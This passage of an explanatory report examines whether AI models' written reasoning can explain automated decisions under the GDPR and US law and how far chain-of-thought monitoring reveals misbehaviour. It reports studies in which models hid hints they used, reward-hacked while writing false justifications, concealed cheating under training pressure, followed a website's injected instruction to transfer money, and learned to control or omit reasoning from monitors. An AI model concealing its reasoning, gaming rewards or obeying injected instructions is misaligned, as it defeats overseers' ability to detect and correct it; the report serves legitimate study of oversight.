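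CK challenged that decision before the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the law required, and what should happen if the information was a trade secret.

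The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so that she can understand which of her data the agency used and effectively contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

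### Would raw reasoning or a summary be enough?

The CJEU's case was about a credit score, and a language model's reasoning raises some new difficulties. The court's test still gives a fairly good idea of which replies a hospital could send.

| Reply to the applicant | Would it meet the test? |
|---|---|
| The complete raw reasoning, thousands of words long | Probably not by itself |
| "The tool compared your work history with the other applications." | No, because she cannot tell what counted against her |
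| "Your certificate had expired." | No, if the gap decided the result |
| "The tool marked you down because you listed no work from March 2021 to June 2022. With a job in that period, it would usually have put you in the first group." | Probably, if tests support it |

Some raw reasoning is easy to read, and the applicant would learn a good deal from the few lines in the hospital example. But the full text can be far longer, and sending her all of it would come close to the description of every step that the CJEU considered inadequate. A chain of thought also does not always show what produced the result, so the hospital could not assume that it describes the principles actually applied.

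A summary is more likely to be concise and intelligible. The summary in the hospital example fails because it is vague, like the statement about "equal weighting". A more specific summary could pass if the hospital had checked it.

An explanation written after the score may also fail to match how the score was reached. In the Austrian case, the agency's information made CK look creditworthy, but the refusal was apparently based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain any such difference. A hospital would be in a similar position if it blamed the certificate for a decision it had made because of the gap.

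The last reply in the table relies on the kind of comparison the CJEU suggested. The software company's reruns with and without the gap provide that comparison, so the hospital could send the applicant this reply without having seen any of the reasoning. Günther and colleagues point out that people may assume an explanation also holds for others with a similar background, so the hospital should add that the result applies specifically to her application.

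The explanation helps her contest this decision. If she spent those fifteen months on parental leave, she has grounds to ask whether the tool discriminates against parents. The explanation will not help her much with her next application, because she cannot go back and work during those months.

### Can a company refuse because the reasoning is secret?

A company can object to disclosing particular information, but a data protection authority or court decides whether it must. Under the Austrian judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and may order full or partial disclosure. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion,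 because the balance depends on the individual case.

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that encrypts its model's reasoning can easily show that it tries to keep the text secret. It would find it harder to show that the few lines about one applicant have commercial value, since competitors need such text in bulk.

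The hospital has at most an encrypted copy, so it cannot give the authority a readable one. The authority can demand information from processors as well as controllers, so it could ask the developer if the developer processes the applications on the hospital's behalf.

Even a successful objection would protect only the text. The hospital would still owe the applicant an explanation in another form, because under the GDPR trade secrets do not justify refusing all information. Nannini cites a 2017 argument by Selbst and Powles that organisations cannot lawfully use systems they cannot explain. The CJEU did not go that far, but a hospital that gives no meaningful explanation of an automated rejection breaches Article 15, whatever its supplier's contract says.

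### Is the reasoning itself personal data?

The applicant may also be able to get the text through a separate right in Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data whether or not a decision was automated. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a model's notes about the applicant's certificate and work history plainly relate to her. The definition includes data an organisation has produced itself, and in the Austrian case the CJEU said CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile.

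Two older judgments suggest limits on what people must be told. In Nowak (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked examination paper, and the CJEU held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they expressed an opinion about his work. In YS (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The CJEU held that the facts about them were personal data but the legal analysis was not.

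Most of the hiring model's reasoning resembles the examiner's comments. "No work listed from March 2021 to June 2022" is about the applicant, and so is "Parental leave? Doesn't say", though it is only a guess. The remark that the advertisement accepts people willing to renew their certificate is closer to the legal analysis, because it interprets a rule that applies to everyone. "The others in the pile have no gaps" is partly about other people, so the hospital might have to remove or reword it. The right covers a copy of the data but not always the whole document, so a readable extract could be enough.

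The applicant has good reasons to want this text, even if it would not count as an explanation. She could ask the hospital to correct a date that the model had misread. She might also find that the model had inferred she was ill during the gap, which a vague summary could hide. The GDPR generally prohibits automated decisions based on special categories of data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

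Encryption does not stop the text from being personal data. If the developer holds it as the hospital's processor, the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the developer to help the hospital answer such requests. This may give the hospital a firmer basis for demanding the text than anything in the AI Act. The developer could still rely on trade secrecy, because the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, and the same interests would have to be weighed. If the developer had already deleted the text when she asked, it could not provide a copy.

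### Planned changes to the GDPR

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these GDPR rights, but a separate proposal would change the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must still negotiate with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. If they succeed, a model's notes about an applicant would still count as personal data.

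The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would let controllers refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use this to refuse a request from a rejected applicant looking for evidence of discrimination. The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even where a human could have made them. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), published in the German outlet netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Turki gives the example of Uber drivers, who have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

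### American rules that require reasons

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

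The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A bank could therefore write "length of employment" without disclosing any of a model's reasoning. But it would first have to establish that this was a principal reason, and if it relied on a summary of the model's reasoning that left out the deciding factor, it could send a false notice. These rules are narrower than the GDPR's right to an explanation, but they give the applicant specific reasons without requiring her to prove that the decision was automated.

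Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, was meant to extend this approach to hiring, housing and other important decisions. As passed, it required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had used. People could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers could withhold trade secrets, but had to tell the person that they were doing so and on what basis. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, and debate about rewriting it continued, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to companies' current duties.

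## How much does written reasoning reveal about what a model is doing?

The software company that wants its supplier's raw reasoning, the applicant who requests the notes about her, and the developer that keeps the reasoning for monitoring all assume that written reasoning is informative. Research since 2025 only partly supports that assumption. Written reasoning often reveals misconduct, but it also regularly omits what decided an answer, and some of the newest models write less of it.

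### Incomplete reasoning can still expose misconduct

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Faithfulness is narrower because it concerns only the factors behind an answer.

Suppose an applicant once worked at the hospital, and the software company has told the model not to use health information. The chain of thought reads: "Former employee. Staff record shows 40 days' sick leave in 2022. Certificate lapsed. Second group." The text does not show whether, or how much, the sick leave affected the result, so it explains the result poorly. But it does show that the model looked at information it had been told not to use, and the overseer could suspend the tool for that reason alone.

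Reasoning could also be faithful but useless to a monitor, if the model recorded every factor it used in a shorthand that nobody else could read.

### What models left out when researchers planted hints

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another placed the answer in the data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

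Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. One hint told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, which an overseer would want to know about. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space.

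In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions where choosing a wrong, hinted answer earned points. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

The model could use these hints by simply copying the answer, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that a model can solve only by reasoning at length. They do give reason for concern about hiring, because marking an applicant down for a fifteen-month employment gap takes no calculation either. A model could easily do it without writing anything about the gap.

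### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

Three months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, including Pachocki, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), on the uses and limits of reading a model's reasoning. The paper distinguishes between a model's need to reason in text, which comes from the way most current models work, and its tendency to do so, which can disappear with a change in training.

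Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer does some calculations and passes the results up to the next. Results can return to a lower layer only when the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem requires 300 steps, each depending on the one before. The model cannot finish all the steps in the course of producing one token, so it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication.

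If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought. People can usually understand it, because models learn to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues point to models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, and to one that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. But they do not claim that incriminating reasoning will always appear in the text. A model might write down only the harmless steps, and some harmful actions may need hardly any reasoning.

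They also listed changes that could make reasoning less readable. Developers might penalize its content, as Baker and colleagues had done in their experiment, or reward short reasoning, which could lead models to skip important steps. Much more training on results alone could make the text drift from ordinary language. New designs might let models reason at length without writing. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the text, because doing so could let users report problems but might also put pressure on developers to make it look safe.

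### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published a more systematic attempt at measurement, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The researchers gave one model, the monitor, a record of another model's work and asked it about what the other model had done. They then compared its answers with what they knew to be true.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers changed something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and a monitor had to detect whether the change had affected the model's answer. In the second, human experts had worked out the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. In the third, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task. The paper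 includes 13 evaluations in 24 settings, some of them on gender and racial bias.

Their metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose 500 applicants have gaps in their work history, and reruns of the hiring tool show that the gap decided the result for 100 of them. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and flags every application in which the gap seems to have decided the result.

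| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap decided the result | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Gap did not decide the result | 4 | 396 | 400 |

The true positive rate is 40/100, or 0.40, and the true negative rate is 396/400, or 0.99. The score is their product, about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor that never flagged anyone would classify 400 of the 500 applicants correctly, or 80%, but would score 0 because it would miss every real case. One that flagged everyone would also score 0. Flagging half the applications at random would score about 0.25.

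Written reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. In the same example, 40 of the 44 flags are correct, or 91%, so a clear statement in the reasoning is strong evidence of a problem. But the gap also decided the result for 60 of the 456 applicants without a flag, or 13%. The hospital would have put the chance at 20% before anyone read the reasoning, so the absence of a flag lowers the estimate only slightly.

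OpenAI found the models of late 2025 fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether models adapted their moral judgements to please the user. OpenAI also cautioned that artificial tests may not predict how well monitors detect misbehaviour in ordinary use.

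These results look more encouraging than Anthropic's, but the two companies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned a hint. OpenAI's monitor could use indirect evidence, and many of OpenAI's tasks required more reasoning than copying an answer.

### Do summaries preserve the evidence?

OpenAI scored monitors that read raw reasoning, and its comparison included only those outside models whose full chain of thought it could get. The scores do not show how well a hospital could monitor a tool through summaries. A summary can omit evidence that was in the raw reasoning, and it cannot recover a factor that the reasoning never mentioned. It may still help a busy reader find a relevant point in a long text. To measure how much monitoring suffers when summaries replace raw reasoning, a developer could give the same monitor each version and compare the scores.

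In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". The monitor improved more when it could read the model's reasoning about these questions than when it could read only its replies. OpenAI concluded that models were not forthcoming with users but revealed more in their chain of thought. The comparison with reasoning summaries is imperfect, because a different model writes those and has no misconduct of its own to omit. But the result is a reason not to treat an agent's account of its work as a substitute for its chain of thought.

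### How well can models control their reasoning?

If a model could control what its written reasoning says while still solving the task, a monitor could no longer trust that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models for this ability on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a standard test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. OpenAI calls the share of successful attempts a model's controllability.

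The leading models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models and fell as reasoning grew longer. In one small open-weight model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability only slightly.

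Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a motive, and OpenAI presented the test as an early warning. OpenAI did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. Low scores may also have been less universal than they seemed. According to the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very high controllability, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist yet.

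### What OpenAI found in Astra

Six months later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reported a sharp change. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessors on the same kind of instructions, using chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens) because longer reasoning is harder to control.

| Model | Share of instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
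|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, OpenAI asked three models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the instruction, then failed to do so. Astra followed it from the first word. All three got the right answer to the problem.

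A model that can shape its reasoning may not tend to do so. OpenAI separately tested how much Astra's written reasoning revealed when nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the result depended on what the monitor could read.

| What the monitor read | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The task and the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
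| The task, actions and answers | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Astra scored lower mostly because it wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they lacked evidence that the monitor needed. The gap was particularly large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than its predecessor. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

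In two tests, a gap remained between Astra's written reasoning and what influenced its answers. In one, OpenAI changed the prompts for health questions to see whether the change would affect the answers. It did, but Astra's reasoning made it look as though the model had reached them independently. Oddly, Astra's final answers in this test mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so a user who saw only the answer was more likely to learn of it than before.

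OpenAI still found that monitors that could read the reasoning did much better overall than monitors that saw only actions and answers. It also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated, harmless-looking text. This is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out at least some of their reasoning on hard tasks.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests indicated that the model behaved better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but some of the difference could reflect missed cases, because OpenAI's other tests had shown that monitors generally detect less in Astra even when they can read everything. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond a certain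 limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not specify the limit.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI on 2 December, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They used mathematics problems to measure what models can do without writing any steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

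AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without being asked.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

OpenAI reportedly uses a method called "recurrent depth" in Astra, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. A model with this design, also known as a looped Transformer, sends its internal results through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the imaginary model with 100 layers passed its results through them three times, it could complete all 300 steps before producing a single token. It would no longer have to write down intermediate results for that problem, though it would still have to for a longer one.

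Korbak and colleagues had named such designs as a threat in 2025. They suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and document the decision in the system card. Constantin pointed out that Pachocki had co-written that advice and was now defending Astra.

OpenAI replied that it is "quite confident" that changes in the model's design do not explain why Astra's controllability rose more than that of other models. This leaves open whether the design helps Astra solve problems without written reasoning, which is the more direct concern about recurrent depth. OpenAI did observe that this ability and controllability increased together.

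Several of the experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and extending it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". This fear is reasonable because each additional pass through the layers lets a model do more work without writing. But the public evidence does not establish how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's decline, and at least some of the decline probably has other causes.

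### Why the text is becoming less informative

Three days after the system card appeared, Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, and gave three causes. The first is that models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. An AI hiring agent, for example, might reason about an applicant, write to the recruiter and then continue reasoning. OpenAI has to train the message to the recruiter to be honest and polite, which makes it harder to separate the text it scores from the text it leaves unscored.

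Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, which the controllability tests measure. As pretraining improves, models can do more without written reasoning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined the last two causes. Perplexity, a standard measure of pretraining, is how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some design changes further increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training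 on text written by other models can increase controllability.

OpenAI called both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This conclusion is much more pessimistic than its earlier findings. In December 2025, it had tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline. In March 2026, more reinforcement learning was associated with lower controllability in the small open-weight model. Astra's controllability instead rose during reinforcement learning, and in September OpenAI was still investigating why.

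Perplexity poses an especially awkward problem because developers lower it, by improving their models' predictions, to make the models better at everything. They could decide not to use recurrent depth, but they are unlikely to stop improving prediction. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish figures on it. Better prediction would therefore have made monitoring harder even if OpenAI had kept the old design.

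Training on the reasoning itself remains a separate danger. In a passage Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, Google describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the reasoning. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Google's run supports what Baker and colleagues found at OpenAI, but it does not explain Astra, since OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on that model.

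### Training models to write more revealing reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

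Suppose the hiring tool puts half of all applicants in each group. Before seeing the reasoning, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group, as with a coin toss. If the reasoning always makes the group clear, it removes that uncertainty, and the mutual information is one bit. If the model writes the same empty phrases about everyone, the reader learns nothing about the group, and the mutual information is zero.

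The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, each for a different reason. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had learned from artificial documents. The extra training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from the reasoning of models that had no such damage.

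Bakker and Anwar stress in their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that the method uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. But the method requires developers to train on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has committed not to do directly. A developer would have to be confident that rewarding informative reasoning does not cause the same concealment as penalizing bad reasoning did.

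The measure also has a weakness that matters for contested decisions, because a model could in principle earn a high reward for a false explanation that always matched its answers. For example, "Certificate lapsed, so second group" lets a reader predict the result perfectly, even if the gap was the real cause. Anwar and Bakker report that reasoning became more faithful as monitorability improved, which suggests that such explanations were not rewarded on a large scale in their tests. It is not known whether the method would work as well on a model like Astra.

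### What a duty to show reasoning would yield

The value of a disclosure duty would depend heavily on the task. The duty would produce a useful record if the task is too long for a model to complete without writing, but only whatever the model happens to write if it can complete the task without doing so.

| System | Does the model have to write out its reasoning? | What disclosure would probably provide |
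|---|---|---|
| Agent that works for hours across a hospital's systems | Yes, for the difficult parts | A long record that often shows plans and misconduct |
| Tool that sorts one job application at a time | Probably very little, with the newest models | Short notes that may omit the deciding factor |
| Credit-scoring formula | There is no written reasoning | Nothing |

This is a problem for the AI Act, because many decisions that it treats as high-risk resemble the second row. Recruiters need a few minutes to judge an application for a payroll job. AISI's 40-minute figure is for mathematics problems, which are a different kind of work, so it cannot be converted into a number of applications. But a model that can solve such problems without writing any steps can probably also compare an applicant's experience with a job advertisement.

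The earlier hospital calculation shows the effect of this loss. Suppose a new version of the model writes shorter notes, and the monitor catches only 10 of the 100 cases in which the gap decided the result, with the same 4 false alarms. The score falls from about 0.40 to 0.10. Ten of the 14 flags are correct, so each flag still deserves attention. But the gap decided the result for 90 of the 486 applicants without a flag, or 18.5%, compared with 20% of all applicants before anyone read the reasoning. The absence of a flag would therefore give an overseer almost no reassurance.

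A provider could also comply with a duty not to withhold reasoning text by choosing a model that writes almost none. The hospital would then see all of the model's written reasoning but learn less than it could have from a summary of an older model's reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. A rule that only forbids withholding text would not protect that ability.

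The software company can encourage the model to write more by choosing a higher setting for reasoning effort, which generally made models easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. It can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that this can give similar results to a larger model at low effort, with reasoning that is easier to monitor, and calls the additional cost a "monitorability tax". For the hiring tool, the company would pay for more tokens per applicant and wait longer for each result. It would still need to rerun applications with details changed, since longer reasoning can still fail to mention the gap.

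The decline also weakens the argument that hiding reasoning protects monitoring, because there is less to protect when a model writes less. The argument still has force for long and difficult tasks, where the text remains the best evidence of what a model is planning. But for a tool that sorts applications in a few lines, OpenAI would be protecting a record from which its own monitors may no longer be able to learn why an applicant was put in the second group.

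## Does showing reasoning make human overseers better at their job?

Written reasoning can help an overseer by revealing a mistake that the answer alone does not show. If the hiring tool misreads the date on a certificate, an overseer who sees that date in the reasoning can compare it with the application and override the result. But language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so an overseer who reads a sensible-sounding case for putting someone in the second group may be persuaded and stop looking for problems. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found signs of both effects. People were good at finding errors in short steps they could check, but when they could not check the steps, seeing the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting wrong answers.

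### What earlier research found

Well before reasoning models existed, researchers were testing whether explanations help people work with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone. It reported each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

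People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so accepting all its answers would have been more accurate. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

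This is awkward for human oversight, because a person who has the final say and gets worse results than the AI alone is overturning more right answers than wrong ones. As models improve, more overseers may be in this position. However, the analysis measured average performance on each task, and an overseer might lower the average slightly and still prevent a rare, serious error, such as discrimination against parents.

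### Experiments with models' reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the most direct test of the kind of reasoning that developers now hide. The researchers gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, and judged which were right. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, and the researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes.

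There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some form of explanation.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
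| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, raw reasoning led people to accept more right answers, compared with the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. It improved their judgement overall but did not help them catch errors, which is an overseer's main task. Participants who read the model's full reasoning still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. These results only partly support the study's conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

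People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments for and against the answer. But each group's rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain both the seven-point gap between this group and the answer-only group and the small advantage of summaries over raw reasoning.

Participants' opinions about whether the raw reasoning helped them were a poor guide to how well they judged the AI's answers. When they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged correctly 67% of the time, partly because the reasoning they found unhelpful more often came with a wrong answer. Confusing reasoning can thus be a useful warning, which a tidier summary might remove.

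People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty participants saw reasoning in six formats for problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and some of the solutions contained a single planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With the most popular format, which put a plan before the solution, those rates were 57.1% and 19.2%.

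The two experiments are compatible, because the solutions in the second one had about four steps and readers could check most of those steps against the question. The line "Certificate from 2019, valid five years" in the hospital example is equally easy to check. But Lim and colleagues used short explanations a model wrote on request, so their result may not apply to thousands of words of raw reasoning.

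Errors of omission are harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning contained an error. Each person read the reasoning for one case, in which the model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable.

| Flaw that the researchers planted | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
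| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented fact | 66.3% |

The low figure for omissions matters because omissions were also the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of the six models Park and colleagues examined. The summary in the hospital example that mentions only "work history" has this flaw. Park's participants could at least compare the reasoning with the scenario in front of them. But if a model's reasoning never mentions that a fifteen-month gap decided the result, even a careful recruiter may not notice the omission, since the rest of the argument can be complete and correct.

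Readers also noticed fewer errors when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", although this tone did not make them trust the model more. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict. A recruiter who already doubts applicants with career breaks might therefore be the least likely to question a tool that marks those applicants down.

Readers can partly avoid this problem by checking something outside the model's argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied how people used a model's answers to factual questions, and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Quoting passages from the application could have a similar effect with the hiring tool.

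### Do oversight rules ask for something people cannot do?

Automation bias has serious consequences outside the laboratory. In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after facial recognition software identified her as a match. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, according to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. The software's manufacturer said that trained police officers must independently corroborate any match. It is unclear how much the police did to corroborate this one, but Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

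The software gave no written reasoning, and describing how it compared two faces would hardly have helped, because the police needed to find out where Lipps had been. A rule that a human must check the result achieved little because nobody made sure the check happened.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the harm. He would rather make institutions justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt it. According to the Ford School (2025), he has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases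 to review on a tight schedule.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a "human in the loop" as American policymakers' default answer to the risks of AI in government. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase to greenwashing because it can make a system sound safe without revealing what the human does. They would ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A visible chain of thought improves only what the person can see. It could also make humanwashing easier, because a screen full of reasoning looks like serious oversight whether or not anyone reads it.

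The reply to this criticism is that people oversee AI badly when conditions are bad, and that training, time, authority and better displays can help them do it better. The evidence for this is uneven.

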